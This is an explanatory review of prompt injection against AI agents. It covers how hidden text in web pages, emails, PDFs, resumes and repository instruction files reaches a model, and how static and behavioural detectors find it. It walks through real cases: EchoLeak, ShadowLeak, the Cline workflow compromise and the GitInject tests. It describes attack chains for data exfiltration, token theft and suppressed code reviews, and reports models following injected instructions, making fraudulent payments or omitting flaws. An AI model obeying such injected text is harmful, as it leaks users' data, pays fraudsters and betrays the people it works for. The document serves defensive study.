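# Prompt injection in AI agents: how hidden instructions get in, and how static code checks and behavioural anomaly detection find them

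## What hidden instructions are and how they reach an AI agent

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker places instructions in text that the model will process, and the model follows them as if they came from the developer or the user. An AI agent is a language model that surrounding software runs in a loop, so that it can call tools, such as a file search or an email program, and act on the results. Prompt injection matters most for agents because they read a lot of text by strangers and act with their users' permissions. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, instead of typing them to the agent. A hidden instruction is injected text that the model receives but that a person looking at the same material would probably not notice, such as white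 type on a white page.

### The agent loop

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers on attacks and defences, breaks the loop into six steps. For example, a user might ask an office agent to check a supplier's invoice against the purchase order and email the supplier a payment date.

1. The software puts the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request into the context, which is the text the model receives as input.
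2. In some agents the software also searches a document store and adds relevant passages, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation.
3. The model may write out some reasoning about what to do next.
4. The model produces a tool call: the name of a function and its arguments, in this case a request to read the invoice file.
5. The software runs the function. The model itself opens no files and sends no emails; it only produces text in a format that the software recognises as a request.
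6. The software adds the result, here the full text of the invoice, to the context, and the loop goes back to step 2.

The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of calling another tool. The model usually receives the whole accumulated context on every pass, so a sentence from the invoice can still affect a tool call ten steps later. Text turns into action only at step 5, so that is the natural place to check what the agent does.

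### Why the loop is exposed

Wang and colleagues sort an agent's inputs by how much trust they deserve. The system prompt and the user's request count as trusted, but tool results do not, because whoever runs the agent does not fully control the environment that produces them. Retrieved passages and training data fall in between, because most papers treat them as trusted but some attacks start there. All of this text shares one context, with only textual separators between the parts.

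Ordinary software can keep instructions separate from data. A program that looks up a customer in a database, for example, can use a parameterised query, which sends the command and the customer's name separately, so the database engine never runs the name as a command, whatever it contains. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the tokens so far, and that calculation has no separate categories for instructions and data. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as database injection was. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a component with high privileges that an outsider can manipulate into using them on the outsider's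 behalf.

Developers do label the parts with role tags, which mark where the user's message, a tool's result or the model's own reasoning begins and ends, and they train models to give some roles precedence over others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models identify roles by these tags. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which tag surrounded a passage. Since the words were the same every time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, the classifier gave the model's reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags,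 which should have made every word register as the user's. The classifier's estimates depended on the style of the writing, and the tags made almost no difference.

The same kind of measurement predicted which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out secret data, the success rate rose from 2% when the classifier measured the least confusion about roles to 70% when it measured the most.

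Training does help, though. Ye and colleagues had agents summarise a web page containing a fake user command. Most of the models they tested complied in 0–2% of attempts, but one open model, gpt-oss-20b, complied in 26%. When the injected text imitated a more trusted kind of writing, all the models complied in 56–70% of attempts. Ye and colleagues argue that a model can resist an injection either by recognising that the text came from a tool or by matching the request to attacks it met in training. They think current defences rely mostly on matching, which would explain why unfamiliar attacks get through. Their data fit this explanation, but the models all date from 2025, and newer ones could well give different results.

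Even if a model kept perfect track of its sources, it could not simply ignore what outside documents contain, because many real tasks depend on them. In these tasks, which Wang and colleagues call context-dependent, the user wants the agent to decide based on what it finds, as when it follows a configuration file. The invoice agent, for example, has to take the amount, the due date and perhaps a payment reference from a stranger's document. Wang and colleagues found that many defences score well on existing benchmarks by suppressing this sort of material, but do badly on tasks that need it.

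### From direct to indirect injection

The first reports concerned much simpler programs than agents. In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which he asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a passage containing a command to output something else. GPT-3 followed the command, even when Goodside's request warned that the text might contain such tricks. A day later, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, a database attack that parameterised queries prevent. Within days, Twitter users were using the same technique on a recruitment startup's bot that replied to any post about remote work.

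According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company had already reported the weakness privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, credits Jon Cefalu with the May report and Goodside with making the problem public. Willison (2025) credits the name "prompt injection" to the Twitter user @himbodhisattva, who used it on 13 May 2022, four months before Willison did.

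In his original post, Willison also hoped that model providers might offer one slot for instructions and separate slots for data. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

The 2022 cases were direct prompt injections, in which the attacker typed the text in. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect kind in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications built on GPT-4. Bing Chat's browser sidebar could read whatever page the user had open, and instructions on the page took effect even when the user couldn't see them. Greshake and colleagues also sketched an attack in which a personal assistant reads an email containing instructions, looks up private data and mails it out, with no person involved. By mid-2025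 this prediction had a close match in EchoLeak, an exploit against Microsoft Copilot in which a crafted email could make the assistant give away sensitive data without any action by the user (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025, *Agentic AI Security*).

Chhabra and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect injection by who the attacker is. The attacker is the agent's own user in a direct injection, and whoever owns or supplies the outside material in an indirect one, where the user is usually the victim. A direct injection can also be accidental, according to *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in the security organisation OWASP's list of risks to language-model applications. This happens when a user's harmless input triggers unexpected behaviour.

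Willison (2024) complained that writers often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions, which distinguish the two by their target. Jailbreaking tries to get past the safety filters in the model itself, for example to obtain instructions for something dangerous. Prompt injection targets an application that combines a developer's trusted text with someone else's untrusted text, and Willison does not count an attack as prompt injection without that combination. OWASP rejects this division and treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Willison's version is more useful for detection because a safety filter looks for harmful content, which an injected instruction may not contain. An order to email three files to a given address, for example, is an ordinary office request and is a problem only if an untrusted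 party wrote it.

### Where the text comes in

Any route by which outside text enters the context can carry an injection. The main ones are these.

| Entry point | How its text reaches the context | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | The agent opens a page or receives search results | Anyone who can publish or comment on a page |
| Email and documents | The agent reads an inbox or opens an attachment | Anyone who can send the user a message or a file |
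| Code repositories | A coding agent reads source files, comments and bug reports | Contributors, authors of imported code, sometimes any member of the public |
| Tool descriptions | The software lists the available tools and what they do, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data | The author of the tool or the operator of its server |
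| Skills | The agent loads a package of written instructions, often with scripts, to learn a task | The skill's author, or anyone who can alter the package |
| Tool results | The software adds the output of each tool call (step 6 of the loop) | Whoever controls the data behind the tool |
| Memory | Notes from earlier sessions come back into the context | Anyone whose text the agent once saved |
| Messages from other agents | One agent's output becomes another agent's input | Whoever has gained control of the sending agent |

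Greshake and colleagues class web pages and code repositories as passive delivery, because the attacker plants the text and waits for an AI system to retrieve it. They class email as active delivery, because the attacker sends the text to a chosen victim. They also describe delivery through the user, who may copy a passage from a website and paste it into a chatbot without noticing the instructions hidden in it.

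An injection can outlast the task in which it arrived if the agent stores it in memory or passes it to other agents. Greshake and colleagues point out that if an agent copies the injected text into its stored notes, the attack survives into later sessions; if an email assistant copies it into outgoing mail, the attack spreads from user to user like a worm. Agents seem particularly likely to follow instructions from other agents. Chhabra and colleagues cite tests by Lupinacci and colleagues in which 94.4% of the agents were vulnerable to prompt injection and all of them were vulnerable to attacks that exploited trust between agents.

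Unlike the content in the other rows, tool descriptions and skills are supposed to contain instructions, so finding an instruction in one doesn't prove an attack. But they normally exist as files before the agent starts work, so someone can inspect them in advance, which isn't possible with an email that hasn't arrived yet.

Attackers have mostly moved towards text that people will not notice. Of the 37 attack papers in Wang and colleagues' survey, 27 study payloads that are invisible in some sense. Some attacks bury the instruction in a long context, encode it, or put it into an image. Others use an algorithm to search for strings that look meaningless to a person but still steer the model. Attackers targeting web agents can also hide instructions in the accessibility tree, a description of the page that browsers prepare for screen readers. Chhabra and colleagues describe a study in which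 triggers placed there collected users' login details.

### A supplier's invoice

The office agent from the start of this section has one tool that searches the company's files, one that reads a file, and one that sends email. When all goes well, its trace (the recorded sequence of tool calls, with their inputs and outputs) is short. The agent reads the invoice, searches for the purchase order, reads it, and emails the supplier a payment date.

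Now suppose that the invoice also contains an instruction, in white type, to find the company's contracts and email them to an address outside the company. The user sees a normal invoice, but the software extracts text regardless of its colour, so the instruction enters the context along with the amount and the due date. If the model follows it, its next tool calls will be to search for the contracts and email them to that address.

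The agent has all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. He argues that any system combining all three is open to data theft, but concedes that the trifecta covers only that risk. An invoice with a hidden instruction to pay a different bank account would cause harm without any private file leaving the company.

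One remedy is to remove one of the parts. David C quotes a rule, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing a party's text should keep only that party's privileges. If the rule were applied strictly, the agent would lose its file search as soon as it opened the invoice, so it could not find the purchase order. The legitimate task needs the same tools as the attack. A normal run and a hijacked one differ in which files the agent looks for, where it sends them, and whose words led it to do so.

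### Static analysis

Static analysis examines code, configuration or text without running it. One type, taint analysis, checks whether untrusted data can travel from where it enters a program (the source) to a dangerous operation (the sink). Willison explained the name "prompt injection" with a database query like the one below, which has an added first line to show where the user's text enters.

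```python
username = request.args["username"]                              # source
sql = "select * from users where username = '" + username + "'"
cursor.execute(sql)                                              # sink
```

A taint analyser marks `username` as untrusted on the first line. The second line builds `sql` from `username`, so the analyser marks `sql` too. On the third line, a marked value reaches a function that runs database commands, and the analyser reports a path from source to sink. It can find this path without running the program or waiting for an attack. A step that makes the data safe is called a sanitizer, and if the analyser recognises one on the path, it drops the warning. The usual fix here is a parameterised query, which keeps the username out of the command.

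Agents make this tracking much harder because the model sits between the function that reads the invoice and the function that sends email, and no line of code records which words in the context led to which argument of the next call. An analyser can treat all model output as untrusted and report a path in nearly every useful agent, or treat it as clean and miss the attack. For the invoice agent, treating the output as untrusted gives a correct warning that outside text can influence a function that emails outsiders. That warning appears before any supplier has sent anything, and it is equally true if no malicious invoice ever arrives. To find the hidden sentence itself, a static check would have to scan the invoice's text when it arrives.

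### Behavioural anomaly detection

Behavioural anomaly detection uses the trace to flag actions that depart from a model of how the agent normally behaves or from what the current task requires. An action can be unusual for the agent and still be what the task requires. For example, an agent that has only ever emailed ten suppliers might email a new address because the user asked it to that morning.

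Either comparison needs records. David C recommends that operators identify what normal operation looks like and log enough to recognise departures from it, which may include the model's full input and output and every tool call. Failed calls are also worth checking, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get an injection right, and the early ones may cause errors.

In the invoice case, this kind of detector could react to the search for contracts, which has nothing to do with checking an invoice, or to the attachments bound for an unknown address, without finding or understanding the white text. To prevent the theft, it must react before the software sends the attachments. If it reacts a minute later, the company only learns what it has lost. An injection that uses only familiar actions is harder to catch. If the agent pays suppliers every day, a payment to an altered account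 number may look like all the others.

A static check can find a dangerous path in the agent's code before anyone attacks, even if no run has ever taken it, but it cannot determine whether a given run will go wrong. A behavioural check examines only what the agent does. It can catch an attack that arrived by a route nobody had thought of, but it cannot reveal a weakness until something has exploited it.

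### How to measure a detector

Both kinds of check raise false alarms and miss real attacks, and researchers report these errors with a few standard ratios. Write $TP$ for attacks that raise an alarm, $FN$ for attacks that do not, $FP$ for harmless cases that raise an alarm, and $TN$ for harmless cases that pass quietly. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}.$$

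In an invented example, the office agent processes 1,000 invoices, 50 of which carry a hidden instruction. A detector raises an alarm on 40 of those 50 and on 19 of the 950 harmless ones. Its recall is 40/50, or 80%, and its false-positive rate is 19/950, or 2%. Its precision is 40/59, or about 68%, so about one alarm in three is false. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are attacks, so the same detector would have lower precision if attacks were rarer.

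Studies of defences often also report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted injections that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. This rate measures the whole system, including the model. A detector with 80% recall will not necessarily cut successful attacks by 80%, because the model would have ignored some injections anyway, and the injections the detector misses may be the ones the model would have obeyed.

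## Hidden text in web pages, emails and documents

A web page can hide text from its readers, as the supplier's invoice did with white type. The page arrives as source code containing the text and styling rules for its size, colour and position, and the browser applies those rules before it draws anything. A browser shows only the first of the three lines in this harmless example.

```html
<p>Invoice 4417. Total due: 1,200 euros.</p>
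<p style="display:none">Draft layout, version 3.</p>
<!-- Template last edited in May -->
```

The same hidden text can reach one agent and not another, depending on how each one reads the page. A simple text extractor strips out the tags and keeps the words between them, so it would return the first two lines. Software that gives the model the raw source would pass on all three. An agent that works only from screenshots would get just the one line a person sees.

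### Where text hides

Styling offers the most ways to hide text on a web page. It can shrink the text to one pixel, make it almost transparent, move it off the screen, or stop it from displaying at all. Four of the ten injected texts in Mayur Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which the security company Forcepoint published in April 2026, were hidden with styling. Another four were in comments, which are notes that programmers leave in source code and that browsers don't display.

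The last of Sewani's ten was in plain view, and another was in the page's metadata, which describes the page to search engines and other software. The security company Zscaler also found metadata containing a false claim that developers had to buy a licence (*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). Zscaler suspects that agents may give such structured data more weight than ordinary text, but says this varies by agent.

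Attackers can also hide instructions in characters that don't appear on screen, which are part of Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. These characters can survive copying and pasting when styling does not. Attackers can also use them to steal data. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, found in February 2024, in which a phishing email made the assistant search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link as invisible characters. The user still had to click the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

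A PDF file stores text as characters with fonts, colours and positions. A viewer uses this information to draw the page, while an extractor just lists the characters. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways to hide text from a person while an extractor can still read it: matching the text to the background, making it tiny, placing it off the page or behind another object, and putting it in a layer that extractors read but viewers don't show.

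Emails often use the same markup as web pages, so attackers can hide text in them in the same ways. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a demonstration attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to a Gmail account. An email contained visually hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address with the data included in it. OpenAI had fixed the problem by early August 2025, and there was no evidence of a campaign against real users.

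However, plenty of hidden text has an ordinary purpose. Websites include labels that only screen readers announce and menus that stay invisible until someone clicks. Scanning software often puts an invisible layer of recognised text under the image of a page to make it searchable. One of the injections Sewani found used the standard styling class for screen-reader text, so the class name alone would not have distinguished it from legitimate labels.

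### Injections on the public web

In April 2026, Google published the broadest search for prompt injections on the web. Its researchers used Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages, mostly static and in English. They first looked for phrases common in prompt injections. They then used Google's Gemini model to assess the intent of each match and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people checked the results.

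Most of the injections Google found were fairly harmless. Some site owners wanted AI assistants to change their tone as a joke, or to add useful context to a summary. Others promoted their own business or tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and several were meant to delete the files on the reader's computer. Google considered its deletion example unlikely to work, and thought most of the writers were individuals running experiments or pranks.

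Google also repeated the search on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It didn't give counts, so the rise could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200, or say whether it adjusted for differences in snapshot size. The archive leaves out most social media and sites that require a login, and the first filter would miss any injection with unusual wording. I think the 32% is decent evidence that more people are trying this, but it doesn't show how often an agent encounters a malicious page or follows its instructions.

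Sewani found his ten payloads by searching live sites for four stock phrases and chose them to illustrate techniques, so they can't be used to estimate rates. Their aims varied widely. One contained complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, another was a request for a secret API key (a password that programs use), and the one in plain view was a command to delete what looked like a backup folder. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes several of the others as fairly innocuous. One was a request for a poem about corn, and another was an instruction that summaries credit the site's author and repeat the word "cows".

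Sewani's evidence is the source code of the pages. He reports no agent that acted and no victim, though he concludes that every case ends with an agent taking a real action. He also takes similar wording on several sites as a sign of organised tooling, but it could also come from people copying each other's jokes. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

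Zscaler's two cases look more like deliberate fraud. In the first, the attackers built a documentation site for a fake Python library and filled it with keywords to make it rank highly in searches. Off-screen text and metadata presented a $3 licence as the fix for a software error. The attackers had ten code repositories linking to similar sites. The second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions for models to treat the fake address as official.

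To test whether the payment scam could work, Zscaler built an agent with browsing and payment tools, set no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox with 26 models. Four made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler does not report how many times it ran each model, so these results do not give an attack success rate. If the agent had needed its user's approval for payments, the user could have refused.

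None of the 26 models accepted the fake DeBank site when they had the real site for comparison. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when given other web sources but not the official address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake page.

This evidence does not show that anyone lost money. The cryptocurrency wallet in the payment scam had received funds, but in larger amounts than the page requested, and Zscaler thinks the attacker may have used it in earlier schemes. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the right size might have come from a person rather than an AI agent. The OECD's incident database entry, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), nevertheless attributes financial losses to the campaigns, in a summary that the OECD labels as AI-generated.

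### Hidden text in 196,682 resumes

Zhang and colleagues examined 196,682 resumes from the recruitment company hireEZ and flagged 2,030, or about 1%, as containing hidden text meant to influence automated screening. The web reports lack a known total number of documents from which to calculate such a rate.

Over 90% of the flagged resumes hid lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement, and contained no instructions. About 140 resumes, or one in 1,400, contained a hidden instruction in the sense used here (calculated from the shares Zhang and colleagues give for their two datasets). Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before screening with language models was common, because older software also matched keywords.

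Zhang and colleagues suggest that invented skills may work better than commands, since many systems first sort a resume into fields such as education and experience. This sorting is likely to drop a stray command, while a fake skill ends up in the skills field. They did not test this, or whether any hidden text changed a hiring decision. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites controlled experiments by other researchers in which hidden self-promotion improved an applicant's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them cheated, but the advantage collapsed when many did.

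Phishing emails can also contain hidden text without instructions. Sublime Security, an email security company, found messages padded with text from a legitimate newsletter, apparently to make an AI-based filter classify them as harmless. Sublime's system still caught the example the company describes, because of other signs such as suspicious links and a first-time sender.

In Zhang and colleagues' longer dataset, the share of resumes with hidden injections was 0.6–0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell back to 0.67% by late 2025. They estimate that the number of such resumes still grew in their other dataset, because the total number of resumes grew faster than the share fell. The study's abstract says that hidden injections have increased noticeably over the past one to two years, but the trend is less clear in the data.

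### Comparing the page with its text

The resume study is also the best test here of a static check on documents. This kind of check compares what a person would see with what an extractor returns, and Zhang and colleagues built two versions of it.

The cheaper one first applies rules to each piece of text. It measures the font size, how much visible ink the text leaves on the page, and how much the pixels around it vary. It also computes the distance between the colour of the text and that of the background,

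$$d = \sqrt{(R_t-R_b)^2 + (G_t-G_b)^2 + (B_t-B_b)^2},$$

where $R$, $G$ and $B$ are the amounts of red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 255, and the subscripts stand for text and background. White on white gives 0, and black on white gives about 442. If any measurement falls below its threshold, a language model reads the suspicious excerpt and judges whether someone hid it on purpose. Only about 2% of resumes get that far, so the check takes 1.35 seconds and costs a hundredth of a cent per resume on average.

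In the other version, a model that can read images compares the rendered pages with the full extracted text to find words that appear only in the text. This version takes about 25 seconds and costs over a hundred times as much. Both versions produced results for 62,029 resumes, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

| Result | Resumes | Checked by hand | Real hidden injections |
|---|---|---|---|
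| Both versions raised an alarm | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the rule-based version did | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the image-based version did | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither did | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

From these samples, Zhang and colleagues estimate a precision of 86.1% for the rule-based version and 92.7% for the image-based one. Decorative text, leftover watermarks and unusual headers caused many of the rule-based version's false alarms. The image-based version sometimes reported visible text as hidden and often timed out on very long resumes.

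Recall is much harder to estimate. Finding no injections in a sample of 100 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, by the usual 95% limit. In a pool of 61,151, that rate would mean about 1,800 missed injections, more than twice the number of alarms the rule-based version raised. Because of possible misses, the researchers call their 1% prevalence figure a conservative lower bound, but it also includes false alarms. At 86.1% precision, about 1,750 of the 2,030 flagged resumes would be real cases, giving a prevalence of 0.9%.

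### Cleaning and classifying the text

Software can remove hidden text before it reaches the model, without evaluating it first. Forcepoint's *Invisible Prompts Turn AI Summaries into Attack Vectors* recommends stripping out text that styling hides and normalising Unicode, which means converting different encodings of the same character into one standard form. Standard normalisation does not delete every invisible character, so removing the rest takes a separate step. Removal can also damage legitimate documents, because Persian and some Indian scripts use invisible characters to control how letters join, and the hidden layer of a scanned PDF may be its only text.

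Pattern rules search for typical phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. They are fast, but Google found that most of the matches on the web were harmless, because security researchers quote these phrases when they write about prompt injection. To protect readers, an article by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, even opens with a visible instruction asking AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands it quotes.

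Text classifiers are models trained or prompted to recognise injections from their wording. Zhang and colleagues tested three on 10,000 resumes, 100 of which contained hidden injections. PromptArmor found 7 of the 100 and PromptGuard found 5, and around half of their alarms were false. DataSentinel found 87, but its precision was 0.9%, so it must have flagged more than 9,000 resumes.

The 100 positive cases were resumes that both of the researchers' own detectors had already flagged. This test was hard for the classifiers because most of those resumes probably contained fake skills and no instructions. A hidden line claiming experience with Python reads the same as a visible one, so no classifier that receives only the text could tell them apart. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well these classifiers recognise actual commands.

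### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, the exploit mentioned earlier, used actual instructions and still got past a classifier. It targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their emails and files. Researchers at Aim Labs built a working attack and reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls the technique an "LLM Scope Violation" because text from outside the organisation led the model to disclose data from inside it. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack chain from public material.

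1. An outsider emails an employee. The message contains instructions that Copilot will follow, but they read like an ordinary business request to the recipient, and Microsoft's injection classifier lets them through.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material, and both enter the context.
3. The model follows the instructions and writes sensitive details from the context into a web address in its answer. Copilot has a filter that removes links to outside sites, but it doesn't recognise the format of this one.
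4. The address is that of an image, so the employee's chat window requests it automatically. The window accepts images only from approved domains, but one of these is a Microsoft Teams service that will fetch content from elsewhere. Through that service, the request reaches the attacker's server with the data in it.

The employee has to use Copilot but does not have to click on anything, which is why Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click". The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee might have noticed only a broken image. Willison (2025) regards EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products, and as another example of the lethal trifecta.

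Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published it as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June. It rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both scores rate what an attacker could do with the flaw. Aim Labs demonstrated that Copilot could leak data in this way, but Microsoft's advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, lists the flaw as not exploited. Reddy and Gujral likewise report no evidence of attacks on customers, though they did not reproduce the exploit. An attack could still have gone unreported because it leaves so little for the victim to notice, although Microsoft ran the service and was in a better position than its customers to look for traces.

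Comparing the rendered email with its extracted text would probably not have helped, because the instructions relied on their wording, not on invisible type. Reddy and Gujral suggest, but did not test, keeping external emails out of answers to internal questions unless the user asks for them. That would have stopped the attack at step 2, but also prevented some useful answers.

The invoice agent could not adopt that rule, because its job is to read documents from outsiders. Suppose an invoice states, in clearly visible text, that the supplier has changed banks and gives a new account number. The statement contains no suspicious phrase and may well be true. A fraudster could use exactly the same wording, so the company would have to check the account with the supplier.

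## Coding agents in software build pipelines: the GitInject study

Open-source projects keep their code in a repository, usually on a site such as GitHub. Anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Either can start an automated job on a temporary machine. The job follows steps the maintainers wrote in a workflow file, and it may test the code, package it and publish a new version. Developers call this system a build pipeline, or CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery). A job may hold a token that can change the repository, or passwords for the services where users download the software.

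Maintainers use agents in build pipelines to sort issues and review pull requests. A pipeline job without an agent runs the same commands whatever a stranger writes in an issue. If one of the job's steps is an agent, the stranger's text enters the context of a model that may be able to run commands with the job's permissions. Microsoft (2026) has seen injection attempts in public repositories that use agents this way, including one hidden in an HTML comment.

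### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding assistant. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Anthropic's Claude sorted new GitHub issues. According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of what followed (Rizwan, 2026), any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. The workflow copied the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt.

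In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) describes finding the flaw and reporting it privately on 1 January. He had tested it on a copy of the repository, where Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions in his injected title in every attempt. The sorting job could not change Cline's code or publish anything, but Khan and Rizwan both describe how an attacker could get from it to the release process.

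1. An issue title makes the agent run an outsider's program inside the sorting job.
2. The program replaces files in the repository's cache, a store of files that jobs reuse to save time.
3. The nightly release job loads the altered files from the same cache and runs them.
4. The altered files send the release job's publishing tokens to the attacker.

Cline did not act on the report until Khan published it on 9 February. Within 30 minutes it removed the workflow, and it began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong one for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line program. On 17 February, someone used the token that still worked to publish an unauthorised version of the program. This version added only a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, and was available for about eight hours. Cline found no malicious code in it, and Cline's extensions for code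 editors were not affected.

The evidence is stronger for the start and end of this chain than for the steps between. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) used an AI tool to search a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered an issue from 28 January with an injected title similar to Khan's. Khan also noticed failures in the nightly release jobs between 31 January and 3 February that looked like cache tampering, but he considers it unclear whether the intruder got in through the sorting job. Rizwan describes the injection and the cache steps only as things an attacker could do, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen.

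Bargury concludes with high confidence that whoever opened the issue also stole the token and published the release. The dates fit, but the user's account no longer exists and he could not recover the scripts it used. None of these reports includes a log of Claude following the instructions in the issue on Cline's own system.

### Running real workflows

Testing an attack on a copy of a project, as Khan did, avoids putting the real one at risk. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) automates this approach. For each run, its software creates a new public repository, adds the workflow and any passwords it needs, and opens an issue or pull request containing the injection. GitHub runs the workflow as it would for any project. The software then checks the outcome and deletes the repository.

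The GitInject study tested five workflows built on four products. Claude reviewed pull requests in one and sorted issues in another, OpenAI's Codex reviewed pull requests, and Cline and Google's Gemini each ran a general assistant. The study used the vendors' published workflow files, except that it switched the Gemini workflow to a trigger that makes a repository's secrets available. GitHub normally withholds these secrets from jobs that start from an outsider's pull request. Google documents the trigger option with a security warning.

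The Claude and Codex reviewers kept the ordinary trigger. They need vendor keys to run, and the paper does not explain how they obtained them, so these results may apply better to contributors who already have some access than to strangers.

Each of the eleven attacks aimed to steal a credential, get a flawed change through review, list the owner's private repositories, or run up the owner's AI bill. For most of them, the software checked for success by inspecting the repository through GitHub's own interface, for example to see whether a token had appeared in a public comment. A manipulated review leaves no such trace, because the attack succeeds when the reviewer fails to mention a flaw. A Gemini model therefore judged those reviews, and the researchers checked every verdict they reported.

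Isbarov and colleagues tried 23 combinations of attack and workflow, and 15 worked with at least one model. Stealing credentials worked in 5 of 10 combinations, manipulating the review in 5 of 6, listing private repositories in 1 of 3, and running up the owner's bill in all 4. The billing attack used a very long pull request. It cost the owner $1.11 when the agent complied and $0.32 even when the agent refused, because the model still had to process the text.

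The researchers ran each test five times, and on GitHub the five results always agreed. But five runs are few, and five failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to 43%. Khan's result is another reason for caution, because his issue title worked every time on Claude Opus 4.5, while the issue attacks in GitInject all failed on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7. The models, the wording and the commands that each workflow allowed all differed.

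Running real jobs also exposed errors in simulated tests. The researchers took 69 attack cases, of which 14 worked on GitHub, and repeated them in three simulators that imitate an agent's tools. AgentDojo correctly predicted the most successes, 4 of the 14, but it also wrongly predicted success for 8 of the other 55 (29% recall, 33% precision). The other two simulators predicted failure every time, so they missed all 14, yet they matched the GitHub results more often overall (80% against 74%) because most of the attacks had failed there. None of the three was designed to model a build machine. For example, they lacked the credentials that a real job leaves on disk, so an agent that followed the injection found nothing to steal.

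### Instruction files

The most successful attacks in GitInject put the injection in one of the repository's instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md. Maintainers use these files to tell coding agents how to build the project and which conventions to follow, and the agent's software loads them as trusted instructions before the agent reads the pull request. A job that reviews a pull request first copies the proposed version of the repository onto its machine, including any instruction file that the outsider has added or changed. The outsider can therefore instruct the agent that reviews their pull request.

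In one test, the pull request contained a security flaw and an instruction file that excluded that kind of flaw from the review. Claude followed the file and did not report the flaw, although it found the flaw when the file was absent.

| Model | Attacks that worked through issue or pull request text | Attacks that worked through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
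| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
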